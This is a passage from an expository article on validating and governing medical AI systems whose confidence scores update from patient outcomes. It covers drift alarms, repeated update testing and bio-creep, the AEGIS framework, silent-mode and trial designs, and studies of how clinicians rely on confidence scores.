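*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes controls developed at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden for medical AI that manufacturers retrain on new data. Staff label each case by criteria fixed in advance. Experts re-examine some cases and document how they settled any disagreement. Cases that are uncertain or unlike earlier ones stay out of the data until someone resolves them. Each batch has a record of its source, dates, labelling method and reviewers.

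Holding back uncertain cases keeps bad labels out, but it can also create selective feedback, because the system is probably wrong more often on those cases. A hospital therefore needs a deadline for resolving them and a count of those still unresolved.

### How an alarm works, and how late it sounds

An alarm compares recent scores with their outcomes and sounds if the gap exceeds a limit. False alarms are more likely when a check uses fewer cases. If a system's answers are right 89% of the time, the accuracy measured in 2,000 cases has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a limit of 3 points will rarely cause a false alarm. With 200 cases, the standard error is 2.2 points, and chance alone would set off the alarm in about one check in six.

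A large window, though, detects changes slowly. Suppose the scores are correct until accuracy suddenly drops by 10 points, and the alarm checks the latest 2,000 cases after every 500 new ones. At the first check after the drop, a quarter of the cases in the window date from after it, so the average gap between score and accuracy is 2.5 points and the alarm does not sound. At the second check the gap is 5 points and the alarm sounds. At 20 cases a day, that takes 50 days, plus the wait for outcomes. A correction fitted to the same window would remove only half of the error, because half of the cases date from before the drop. Similarly, Jenkins and colleagues note that models built during a steady change end up calibrated to the middle of the data period instead of its end.

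Alarms can also monitor the inputs, which requires no outcomes. Rotalinti (2026) lists reasons why health data change, including new technology that measures more accurately and shifts in patients' age, diet and genetics. In a test on sepsis records, AEGIS compared the distributions of 34 measurements in each new batch with those in earlier data and calculated the share that had shifted. Such an alarm is only a reason to investigate, because a change such as a new blood analyser may shift the inputs without affecting calibration. The alarm can also miss a loss of calibration, since a better treatment may make a risk estimate inaccurate without changing any input.

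### The COVID-19 survival models

The most detailed test of an alarm on patient records is *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. The researchers built three models of 28-day survival from the records of 7,346 patients who entered New York hospitals with COVID-19 in March and April 2020, then applied them to 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022. The alarm used a window of 2,000 patients that moved forward 500 patients at a time. The software updated a model only if its *integrated calibration index* (ICI) exceeded 0.03. The ICI is the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, with the observed probabilities estimated from a smooth curve instead of bins.

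Among the patients admitted in the first weeks, 77.0% survived for 28 days, compared with 89.1% of the later patients. Without updating, the models' predictions became badly miscalibrated:

| | Custom linear model | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICI, never updated | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| ICI, intercept updated | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| ICI, intercept and slope updated | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
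| ICI, same predictors refitted | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| AUROC, never updated | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.762 |
| AUROC, intercept and slope updated | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.759 |

An alarm based on AUROC would probably not have gone off. The custom model's AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758 between its first validation, at a hospital not used in its development, and the later patients, while its ICI rose from 0.047 to 0.119.

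Mortality was 16.2% in the alpha wave, 9.7% in the delta wave and 8.5% in the omicron wave. The updated custom model's calibration differed little by wave, sex, race or ethnicity. The researchers also calculated *net benefit*, which weighs patients correctly selected for treatment against those selected unnecessarily. Over a wide range of treatment thresholds, using the frozen models would have led to worse decisions than treating everyone or no one. The updated models generally had a positive net benefit.

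The software waited until each patient's 28 days had passed before using the outcome. The researchers found that skipping this wait, as in Schnellinger's lung transplant study, made updating look better than it would be in practice. Their study used past records from a single health system, and they chose the window and the 0.03 limit by trying different values, so the same settings may not suit another hospital's patients.

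### Updating continuously or after an alarm

The same study allows a rough comparison between updating at every step and updating only after an alarm. The researchers also used a Bayesian rule to update the logistic regression model at every step. Its ICI was 0.024, worse than the 0.015 achieved when the software adjusted the intercept and slope only after an alarm. The Bayesian rule re-estimated every coefficient, so the difference may come from the method rather than the timing. Even so, waiting for an alarm did no visible harm to calibration, even during a pandemic.

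Waiting for an alarm before updating should help most when nothing has changed, because it would avoid many needless updates. In simulations by Tanner and colleagues, quarterly updating made calibration worse while the event rate was stable.

Continuous updating responds faster, and Jenkins and colleagues expect it to require less manual work once it is running. However, they point out that if a model changes after every case, each version can be tested only on the next case. They propose testing the updating system as a whole through *prequential testing*, which involves recording each prediction before the outcome is known and comparing the two later. This can show that the system has worked well over the past few thousand patients, but not whether today's version is sound.

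If the score is updated only when an alarm goes off, a version may stay in use for months, which gives staff time to test its replacement. For most hospital uses, that extra time seems worth a slower response. Continuous updating makes more sense where outcomes arrive within hours and conditions change quickly.

### Testing an update, again and again

The hospital should test each update on cases that weren't used to fit it. Logistic recalibration doesn't change discrimination, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* notes, so the hospital should compare Brier scores or calibration errors, not AUROCs, which measure only discrimination.

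Even a good test fails if a hospital repeats it often enough. Suppose a vendor proposes 20 updates, none of them better than the current version, and the hospital accepts any that appears better at the 5% significance level. Each has a 95% chance of being correctly refused. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

With monthly updates, the hospital would run 20 tests in under two years. It could test each update at the stricter 0.25% level instead of 5%, which would bring the overall chance of a false pass back to about 5%. But good updates would then fail more often. An improvement large enough to pass a one-sided test 80% of the time at the 5% level would pass only 37% of the time at 0.25%. Restoring the 80% pass rate would take more than twice as many test cases.

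Hospitals may also accept an update that is at most slightly worse than the current version, for instance because it is easier to maintain. If each update may lose up to 1 percentage point of accuracy and is compared only with the version before it, ten updates could lose 10 points in total even though each one passes. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without error guarantees. Two policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes they would have approved without that control.

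Error control of this kind treats all the updates as one long experiment with a limit on the total chance of error. A simple scheme would allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. The tenth test would be allowed only about 0.005%, and almost no update could pass it. Practical schemes have to divide the total more evenly.

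According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), online testing procedures control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout. But hospitals update their scores mainly because that distribution changes. An update may pass a fair test in autumn and still be worse in winter, as happened with the intercept correction in Tanner's COVID-19 study.

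### What a performance guarantee promises

Some update rules, including the Bayesian rules by Feng and colleagues, have a mathematical limit on how much harm they can do. A much simpler Bayesian rule shows how such a limit can arise.

Suppose the frozen system's score is 0.90 and the calibration agent proposes 0.70. The hospital gives each version a weight of one half and displays the weighted average, 0.80. After each outcome, it multiplies each version's weight by the probability that version assigned to that outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the answer is wrong, the frozen version had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.10 and the agent 0.30. The weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the same pair of scores would now give a displayed score of 0.75. If the answer is right, the displayed score would be 0.81.

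For any sequence of outcomes, the probability that the blend gives to the whole sequence is at least half of what the frozen version gives to it. Taking logarithms,

total log loss of blend ≤ total log loss of frozen version + ln 2

The blend's extra loss is at most 0.69 in total, or 0.0007 per case after 1,000 cases. The same limit applies when the blend is compared with the agent's version, so it ends up almost as good as the better of the two.

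This proof doesn't require the patient population to stay the same, so it is more robust than the approval tests. But it covers only the total loss over all cases, so the blend could become worse for a group of 50 patients if it did better on others. The loss is also calculated from the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong.

### Limits, approval, logs and rollback

A cap on step size protects against sudden errors that earlier checks have missed. In the example of false outcomes, 25 false confirmations in a row raised MARGIN's average from 0.60 to 0.86. If the hospital allowed the displayed score to move by only 0.05 a month, the screen would show 0.65 at first, and staff would have time to notice the error. However, a real drop from 0.90 to 0.60 would take six months to appear in full. A second cap should limit the total change since a person last approved the score, because small steps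 add up.

Small changes can also have large effects near a threshold. If clinicians review answers scored below 0.80, moving a common score from 0.79 to 0.81 removes all the patients with that score from review. Before accepting an update, the hospital could rerun the last 1,000 cases and count how many would move into or out of review. This count is probably more useful to the person approving the update than a change in ECE, especially with a few of the affected cases attached.

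The COVID-19 researchers recommend that a clinician, a developer or ideally both review the updates periodically, a looser check than approving each one. AEGIS refers borderline updates to clinicians. The Greek news site Newsbeast points out that AEGIS is a decision-support tool and doesn't replace the manufacturer's responsibilities or the regulator's procedures. Approval can become a habit here too, and someone who has accepted 20 good updates may not read the next one closely.

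Staff should be able to tell from the log which version produced any past patient's score. In the AEGIS design, the log records the performance figures at the time of the decision, the limits in force, the reasons for the decision, and a digital fingerprint of each dataset, which would reveal any later changes to the data. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes append-only logs, which staff can add to but not alter. Repeated overrides by clinicians, declining performance or a safety event in the log could trigger an alert or suspend the system. According to the paper, such controls can't make an unvalidated model safe.

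If a hospital restores an earlier score but leaves false outcomes in the calibration agent's running averages, the bad score will return at the next update. The hospital therefore has to save the averages with each version and remove the false outcomes before restarting. The earlier version may also be out of date by then, in which case the safest choice may be to hide the scores and have clinicians review every case.

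### AEGIS in two tests

Afdideh and colleagues released AEGIS as a preprint in March 2026, and *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October, according to Newsbeast. In each round, AEGIS separately assesses whether to use the newly retrained model and whether the current one is still safe.

The preprint's main test used intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one American hospital, with a model that detects sepsis. The researchers set aside 4,067 patients as a fixed test set and retrained the model in rounds on the others. AEGIS checks the rules in the table from the top and stops at the first that applies:

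| Decision | Rule in the sepsis test | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Corrupted labels and measurements; sensitivity fell to 0.428 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved model's | Sensitivity of 0.702, compared with 0.723 for the first model |
| Conditional approval | 30% to 70% of the measurements shifted, or a concern about fairness or explainability | Half of the new patients came from another hospital; 41% of measurements shifted |
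| Approve | None of the above | Eight of the 11 rounds |

The separate alarm sounds if the model in use performs too poorly on the newest batch, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted. It sounded twice, once in a round when AEGIS approved the new model and once in the last round, when AEGIS rejected the new model, which left no safe version to use.

The researchers designed the last five rounds to trigger each decision, so the test shows that the rules work as software, but not how often they would be right in a hospital. The preprint also lists the new model in the first alarm round as approved, although its sensitivity of 0.697 was 0.026 below the first model's and should have led to clinical review. All 34 measurements had shifted in that round, yet the new model got no extra monitoring, because conditional approval applies only when up to 70% have shifted. A new model did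 get extra monitoring when 41% had shifted. If 80% had shifted, neither conditional approval nor the drift alarm would be triggered.

The limits are also tight for the amount of data. If 8.8% of the test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, sensitivity is estimated from about 360 patients and has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.5-point tolerance. Using the same patients for every model reduces the noise in the comparison, but chance may still cause some referrals to clinical review.

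The rejected model still had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model, but it missed more than half of the sepsis cases because its scores no longer suited the cut-off.

In the second test, a model outlined brain tumours on scans and was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its outlines overlapped with experts'. The fixed test set contained scans from 200 patients who had already been treated. From the seventh round, the training data also included scans taken before surgery. Overlap on the fixed set peaked at 0.742 in that round and fell to 0.698 by the twelfth, while overlap on new batches rose from 0.892 to 0.931 by the eleventh. AEGIS rejected all five models after the seventh round because each scored lower on the fixed set than the last approved model.

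Whether those rejections were right depends on the hospital's patients. A clinic that follows treated patients should want the rejections, while one that plans first operations might have been better off with a later model. A fixed test set makes versions comparable and prevents bio-creep, but it gradually stops resembling current patients. Using it for every update also favours models that happen to suit the patients in the test set.

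### When the test data share the fault

All of these checks can approve a harmful update if the test cases come with the same faulty labels as the cases behind the update. Take the earlier example in which 80% of answers are right, but staff check 90% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones. The agent proposes to raise the score from 0.80 to 0.92. The hospital tests the proposal on fresh cases, labelled in the same way:

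| Displayed score | Brier score in checked cases | Brier score in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (correct) | 0.086 | 0.160 |
| 0.92 (proposed) | 0.071 | 0.174 |

The wrong score does better in the test, and more cases would only make that result look more certain. The alarm also misleads staff. It sounds while the screen shows the correct 0.80, because the apparent gap is 12 points, and stops after the harmful update. A step limit only delays the error, and a reviewer who sees only these figures would have no reason to reject the update.

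AEGIS caught the corrupted batch in the sepsis test because the corruption didn't affect the fixed test set. In a real hospital, the same staff may label both the new batches and the test set, so the check could miss errors that appear in both. Rejecting the model didn't remove the bad data, because AEGIS adds every batch to the training set whatever the decision. By the end, the corrupted batch made up 25,000 of the 48,994 training cases.

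The best protection is a separate source of labels. A hospital could use its random audits only to test updates, not to fit them. In the example, 100 audited answers would give an accuracy of about 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.88, enough to cast doubt on 0.92.

Correct labels don't prevent a mistaken update if treatment has changed the outcome. For the thousand patients at 40% risk, updating the score to 0.20 would improve the Brier score on new treated patients from 0.20 to 0.16, but the lower score would then lead doctors to stop the treatment that made it look right. Only a comparison with patients whose doctors didn't see the score could reveal the mistake. This problem may affect the COVID-19 models to some extent, since the hospitals' triage teams used one of them extensively.

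Tampering can harm a small group of patients without changing the averages. To detect it, Afdideh and colleagues suggest running older approved versions in the background and investigating if the new version's results suddenly differ from theirs, particularly within one group of patients. They haven't tested the idea, and the results would also differ if the new version had correctly adapted to a real change.

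## Evidence needed before clinical use

The checks on each update start only once a calibration agent is running. Before turning the agent on, a hospital needs evidence that it will do more good than harm. Validating the current score can't provide that evidence, because the agent would replace the score before anyone could validate it properly. If the hospital sees 20 cases a day and updates its scores every month, each version lasts for about 600 cases. If staff check a random 5% of those cases, they get 30 labels per version, enough to measure an accuracy of 0.90 only to within about 11 percentage points.

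The procedure stays the same from month to month: the update rule, the sources of the labels and their delays, the limits on each change, and the people who approve it. The labels are part of the procedure because the same rule can behave very differently with a different supply of labels. MARGIN, for example, was far less well calibrated when Armstrong withheld most of the outcomes. Good performance at a hospital that gets scan results within two days is therefore weak evidence for a hospital that relies on billing codes.

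One objection is that a patient gets a single version of the score, not an average over versions, and a procedure that works well over two years can still have a terrible month. Validation therefore has to report the worst period as well as the average. It can proceed in four stages, starting with the cheapest and least risky:

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Whether updating would have kept the scores accurate | How doctors would have responded to the updated scores |
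| Injected faults | How much bad data the procedure can tolerate | Faults that nobody thought to test |
| Silent mode | Whether the procedure works with live data and real delays | What happens to care, and to the labels, once doctors see the scores |
| Randomised comparison | Whether updating improves decisions or outcomes | Rare harms, and effects after the trial ends |

Existing research covers parts of this sequence, but mostly for scores that don't learn from outcomes.

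### Replaying past cases

In a replay, analysts run the calibration agent through old cases in date order. The agent calculates a score for each case using only the labels that the hospital would have had on that day. The analysts store each score before they reveal the outcome, as in the prequential testing that Jenkins and colleagues propose. They also keep the real delays, so a label for admission within 180 days stays hidden until the 180 days are over. HetMedAgent's test did not include this wait.

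Replaying the system on old records can give it information that was not available at the time. If staff corrected a March diagnosis in May, the record may contain only the corrected version, although the system would have had the original in March. The analysts need the data as they stood on the date being replayed.

Analysts should compare the agent with three simpler policies on the same cases and delays: never updating, refitting on a fixed schedule, and correcting only the intercept. If a yearly intercept correction does as well as the agent, the hospital has no reason to accept the extra risk of continuous updating. Analysts should choose settings such as the learning rate on the earlier years and test them on the later ones, because settings chosen on the test years will look better than they are.

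For each policy, the analysts should report the calibration intercept and slope, the AUROC, and the net benefit at the threshold where staff act on the score. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend choosing the decision threshold with clinical experts and patient groups. For a hospital that sends answers with a low confidence score to a clinician, the formula is

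net benefit = (wrong answers reviewed − w × right answers reviewed) / all answers

where w is the cost of reviewing a right answer, relative to the benefit of catching a wrong one. A review threshold of 0.80 implies that the hospital will review four right answers to catch one wrong one, so w is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. In an invented replay of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the policies might compare like this:

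| Policy | Answers reviewed | Wrong answers among them | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | 220 | 60 | 0.020 |
| Updated score | 170 | 70 | 0.045 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 100 | −0.125 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference of 0.025 between the updated and frozen scores is equivalent to catching 25 more wrong answers per 1,000 without reviewing any more right ones. The hospital could not tell from a lower expected calibration error (ECE) whether it had gained such a benefit.

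Analysts should calculate the same measures for each important group of patients and for each month. They should interpret the worst month cautiously, because even a perfectly calibrated system will look miscalibrated in some months by chance. Suppose such a system displays 0.90 for every answer over 24 months, with 600 labelled answers a month. Its observed accuracy in the worst month will typically be about 2.4 percentage points below 90%. With 30 labelled answers a month, the gap is about 11 points. Analysts can estimate the range expected by chance by simulating outcomes many times, assuming every displayed score is right. Only a worst month well outside that range is evidence of a fault.

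### Breaking the procedure on purpose

A replay covers only the faults that occurred in the old data. Analysts can add other faults and compare the results with those of the frozen score. The table gives an example of each of five faults and the result if the agent has no protection against it.

| Fault | How to inject it | Result without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing labels | Delete half of the labels that contradict the system | A true accuracy of 0.80 appears to be 0.89 |
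| Late labels | Hold back all labels for 60 days, then release them together | 1,200 labels arrive at once, and a rule with a memory of 25 cases keeps little except the last few |
| Wrong labels | Reverse a random 5% of labels | A true accuracy of 0.90 appears to be 0.86 |
| Sudden shift | Drop the accuracy overnight from 0.90 to 0.75 | MARGIN's average needs about 27 labelled cases to fall below a review threshold of 0.80 |
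| Treatment effects | Have simulated doctors halve a 40% risk whenever the score is above 30% | The score falls to 20%, and the doctors stop treating |

The most useful test result is how large a fault must be before updating the score is worse than leaving it alone. Suppose updating becomes worse once 3% of labels are wrong. If an audit finds that 6% of the hospital's labels are wrong, the hospital should fix them before going further. It should also set the pass mark before running the tests, since almost any result can seem tolerable afterwards.

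*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault test on a diagnostic agent, though the agent's confidence scores didn't learn from outcomes. The agent, which runs on a hospital's own computers, questions a simulated patient, requests test results from a real patient's record and gives one diagnosis. The main test used 551 past cases from a Boston hospital, covering seven diseases, including appendicitis and pneumonia. The researchers measured confidence by running each case five times and calculating how similar the diagnoses were in meaning, a score they call consistency. They also measured the probability the model gave to its own words and how rarely it hedged.

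They then removed the patient's complaint and history, so that the simulated patient had to make up its answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Consistency also fell sharply, but the other two measures changed much less. In pneumonia cases, both rose and stayed above 0.90 while accuracy dropped. A fixed cut-off on either of those two would have given little warning. A calibration agent might eventually have corrected the scores, but only after the affected patients' outcomes were known.

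The same study includes a real example of a wrong label. The agent consistently diagnosed one patient with epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty pouches on the bowel, which matched the radiology report. The coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis. A calibration agent that learned from billing codes would have counted this sound diagnosis as an error, both for this patient and for every similar one.

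### How many checked cases are enough

To measure an accuracy near 0.90 to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 385 checked answers

If staff check a random 5% of answers, the audit needs 7,700 answers, which takes just over a year at 20 a day. It provides only one figure for one group. For a group that makes up 10% of patients, the same audit would need 77,000 answers and take more than ten years. If staff instead check half of that group's answers, 7,700 answers in total are enough, but the hospital then has to give that group's answers less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

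Measuring calibration across the whole range of scores takes more data than measuring a single accuracy figure. To illustrate this, Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated, yet among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the observed risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the studies. A hospital that ran only one of these studies could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was poorly calibrated.

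*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) suggested including at least 100 patients who had the event being predicted, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* later found that even 200 patients with the event and 200 without can give imprecise estimates, especially of calibration.

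Riley and colleagues replace such rules with a separate sample size calculation for each performance measure, and the study needs the largest result. For a yes-or-no outcome, the measures are the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUROC and the net benefit. In their example of a model that predicts pain intensity, which uses slightly different measures, the four calculations gave 184, 235, 258 and 886 participants. Their method is for testing a fixed model and does not cover the sample size for updating one. A calibration agent adds its own noise, so these numbers are best treated as a minimum.

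Small tests of confidence scores can be misleading. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026), a language model answered medical exam questions, checked its own reasoning for contradictions, and lowered its confidence when it found them. On 100 questions, this raised the AUROC of the confidence scores from 0.54 to 0.68, but on 250 questions from the same source, it lowered the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.56. Martinez treats the larger sets as the main evidence and leaves open whether the scores are good enough to decide which cases should go to a clinician.

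Plans for clinical systems can also rely on small samples. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that would monitor heart and lung surgery patients from consent to rehabilitation. Each agent gives a confidence score for its own reasoning, and the case goes to a clinician if the score is below 0.75. The paper presents a design, not a clinical trial. It acknowledges that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, and requires calibration on the records of 94 patients before clinical use.

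With one checked answer per patient, 94 patients would put an accuracy of 0.90 somewhere between 0.84 and 0.96. The monitoring agent makes a new prediction every 5 to 10 minutes, so the cohort could supply far more than 94 predictions. One day at five-minute intervals would give about 27,000. But successive predictions for the same patient are very similar. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 27,000 predictions contain as much information about accuracy as

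27,072 / (1 + 287 × 0.5) ≈ 187 independent ones

where 287 is the number of other predictions for the same patient. The planned replay test uses the same cohort. Unless the researchers keep some of the 94 patients out of the calibration, the test will flatter the system.

The calibration plan has another problem, which more patients wouldn't solve. It fits the agent's confidence to whether the patient deteriorated instead of whether the agent was right. Suppose the agent predicts every patient's course correctly, with a confidence of 0.95 each time, and 10% of the patients deteriorate. The fitted correction would turn 0.95 into 0.10, and every case would go to a clinician.

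Once the confidence is calibrated, setting the threshold for escalating needs no patient data. Pylarinou and colleagues initially count a missed escalation as three times as bad as an unnecessary one. If c is the chance that the agent can safely act alone, escalating is better when c is less than 3 × (1 − c), which means below 0.75. Weights of 2 and 5, which they also plan to try, give thresholds of 0.67 and 0.83. Choosing a weight is a judgement about harm that a hospital should make openly with its clinicians.

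### Silent mode

In *silent mode*, the system runs on live patients and the agent updates its scores as labels arrive, but the clinicians treating those patients don't see the output. The hospital learns how long labels take to arrive, how many never do, and whether software changes elsewhere interrupt them. The hospital should also run the frozen score silently on the same patients, because this compares the two scores more precisely than testing them on different groups.

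The silent-mode run has to last longer than the delay before outcomes are known. If the outcome is measured at 180 days, a year-long run tests only half a year of updating, because no outcomes are available for the first 180 days. A run that ends before winter also can't show how the agent handles a flu season.

Staff should check a random sample of answers with the scores hidden, since seeing a 0.95 could influence their verdict. Zhang and colleagues used a careful version of this check in the first round of a review of their agent's diagnoses. Physicians made their own diagnosis from the information the agent had, without seeing its answer or the recorded label. They then judged whether the agent's diagnosis and the recorded one were each clinically valid. In 4.4% of the 181 cases across both rounds, the physicians considered the agent's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the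 record, so a hospital that used the record alone would have counted those answers as wrong.

Using another language model to check the answers would be cheaper. In the same review, an automated judge's verdict on the agent's diagnosis matched the physicians' verdict in 167 of 181 cases (92.3%). That is good agreement, but if most of the disagreements went in one direction, the error in the measured accuracy could exceed the 3 points the hospital is trying to achieve. Clinicians would still need to check a random sample of the automated verdicts.

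Silent mode is also the time to set the escalation threshold, because one chosen elsewhere may not work. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule that let the agent handle a case alone if its consistency was at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a clinician. The agent handled 272 of the 551 cases alone and got three wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. The other 279 cases contained 49 errors. With so few cases, the true error rate among those the agent handled alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.2%.

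Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different language model on 990 published case reports, which were harder and more varied. At the best threshold, 0.85, the agent kept 32.0% of cases and was right in 89.9% of them. It made about one error in ten, compared with one in ninety on the Boston cases. Replacing the component that compares the meaning of the five diagnoses raised the share of those Boston cases kept at 0.85 from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each installation needs its own threshold. They also found lower accuracy in older patients, so a hospital should check which patients no clinician reviews.

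Good results in silent mode, when doctors can't see the scores, can disappear after launch, because doctors who see a high score may order fewer of the tests that supplied the agent's labels.

### How people use a confidence score

Experiments on how people use AI advice give some idea of what to expect at that point, although most participants weren't doctors. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans, recruited online, to judge whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, based on a table of facts about each person. Four groups had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and each group saw different information about its reliability. A fifth group, recruited separately, worked without AI.

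The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. By design, it showed suitably low confidence in four of these cases and too much confidence in the other four. The last two columns compare each group's odds of following the wrong advice with the odds in the group that saw only the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Share correct | Odds of following wrong advice, AI unsure | Odds of following wrong advice, AI overconfident |
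|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.780 | | |
| AI's answer only | 0.790 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 0.796 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and confidence score | 0.825 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 0.815 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. A low confidence score worked as a warning, but a high one made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer. A calibration agent that corrected overconfident scores might therefore prevent mistakes, but a bad update that raised them might cause mistakes just as easily. The experiment didn't test either possibility, since the scores never changed in response to outcomes.

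*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article on the same study, applies the results to doctors. According to its abstract, showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures support this only in comparison with showing the confidence score, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. People were more likely to follow overconfident wrong advice when they saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases than when they saw its answer alone.

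Showing a probability doesn't always improve results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw a probability rejected more of the AI's wrong answers on a reasoning task called RAVEN than those who saw a written explanation (37.5% compared with 16.2%), but they also accepted fewer of its right answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%). Seeing the AI's answer alone greatly improved accuracy, and there was no statistical evidence that adding a probability or an explanation improved it further.

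*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to clinical practice. Ten radiology residents in Romania each classified how suspicious 223 breasts looked on mammograms and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. At least four weeks later, they saw the same images again, together with their first answers and an AI's suspicion rating. They changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence rating in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%.

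After the residents saw the AI output, the share of their readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 grew from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two experts' classification rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%. In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence, and for 83% of these changes they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The results were more encouraging for breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to think about a biopsy. The residents put 72.0% of these in the same range before seeing the AI output and 82.3% afterwards.

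Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the images a second time, since no group repeated the task without AI. The experts' opinion was also the only reference standard, and no biopsies confirmed it. Even so, the study is a reason to measure doctors' confidence as well as their decisions in any trial. If a score makes doctors more certain without changing their decisions, they could be less likely to reconsider when a later test gives a conflicting result.

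### A randomised comparison

A trial can test whether updating the scores helps by giving one group frozen scores and another updated scores. As in a trial that hides the score, it is better to randomise doctors or wards than patients, here also because a doctor who saw both kinds of score couldn't learn what 0.80 means in either. A third group with no score would show whether either version is better than usual care, since updated scores could lead to better outcomes than frozen ones even if both did harm.

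The trial protocol should fix the rule for updating the scores but let the scores themselves change. Changing the rule mid-trial would amount to starting a new trial, but a routine update under the rule would not. The protocol also has to state whose outcomes the agent learns from. If it learns from both groups, the outcomes of patients treated under the frozen score will influence the updated score. If it learns only from its own group, it will have fewer outcomes to learn from than in normal use and may adapt more slowly.

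For a fair comparison, the hospital should recalibrate the frozen score just before the trial. If developers last calibrated it five years ago, the updating score will probably perform better, but a single recalibration might have done just as well. After recalibration, the two groups will start with nearly the same scores, so the trial has to last long enough for conditions to change. A trial run in a stable year may show no benefit from updating, or a slight harm of the kind that Tanner and colleagues found in their simulations.

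Proving an effect on patients' health could take a very large trial. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious event under the frozen score. Updating the score changes the decision for one patient in 20 and lowers those patients' risk from 20% to 15%. The overall event rate falls from 10% to 9.75%. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% power would take more than 220,000 patients in each group, and allowing for the similarity between patients of the same doctor would raise that number.

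Measuring doctors' decisions takes far fewer cases. Suppose doctors miss 30% of the system's wrong answers with the frozen score and 20% with the updated one. Detecting that difference takes about 290 wrong answers in each group. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, each group needs about 2,900 cases, and staff have to check all of them to find the wrong answers. If each doctor contributes ten wrong answers, and results from the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs about 4,200 cases.

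Most hospitals could run only the smaller trial, perhaps jointly with other hospitals. It should still record deaths, complications, unnecessary treatments and the time clinicians spend on reviews. This could reveal a large harm but couldn't rule out a small one. Catching more wrong answers is good evidence of benefit only if doctors can use the corrections to help patients, so the trial should also record what doctors do after each correction.

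### What to report

Three guidelines cover most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI (2024) sets out what to report when researchers develop or test a prediction model, and suits replays and silent mode. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small-scale use of an AI system with real clinicians, and emphasises safety, errors and how people use the system. A hospital would be wise to try this step between silent mode and a full trial. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard guideline for randomised trials. Researchers following it report the version of the AI, how they handled poor or missing input data, and how the output contributed to decisions.

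It is hard to name a single version of a score that changes every month. The CONSORT-AI guideline leaves out continuously learning systems, which were discussed during its development, because health care had no real examples at the time. Researchers who test a calibration agent therefore need to report more than the guideline requires. They should publish the update rule with all its settings and a dated list of every version of the score, with the number of patients who received each one. They should also report the updates that reviewers rejected, the time from each answer to its label, and the share of answers that never received a label.

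## What regulators allow to change

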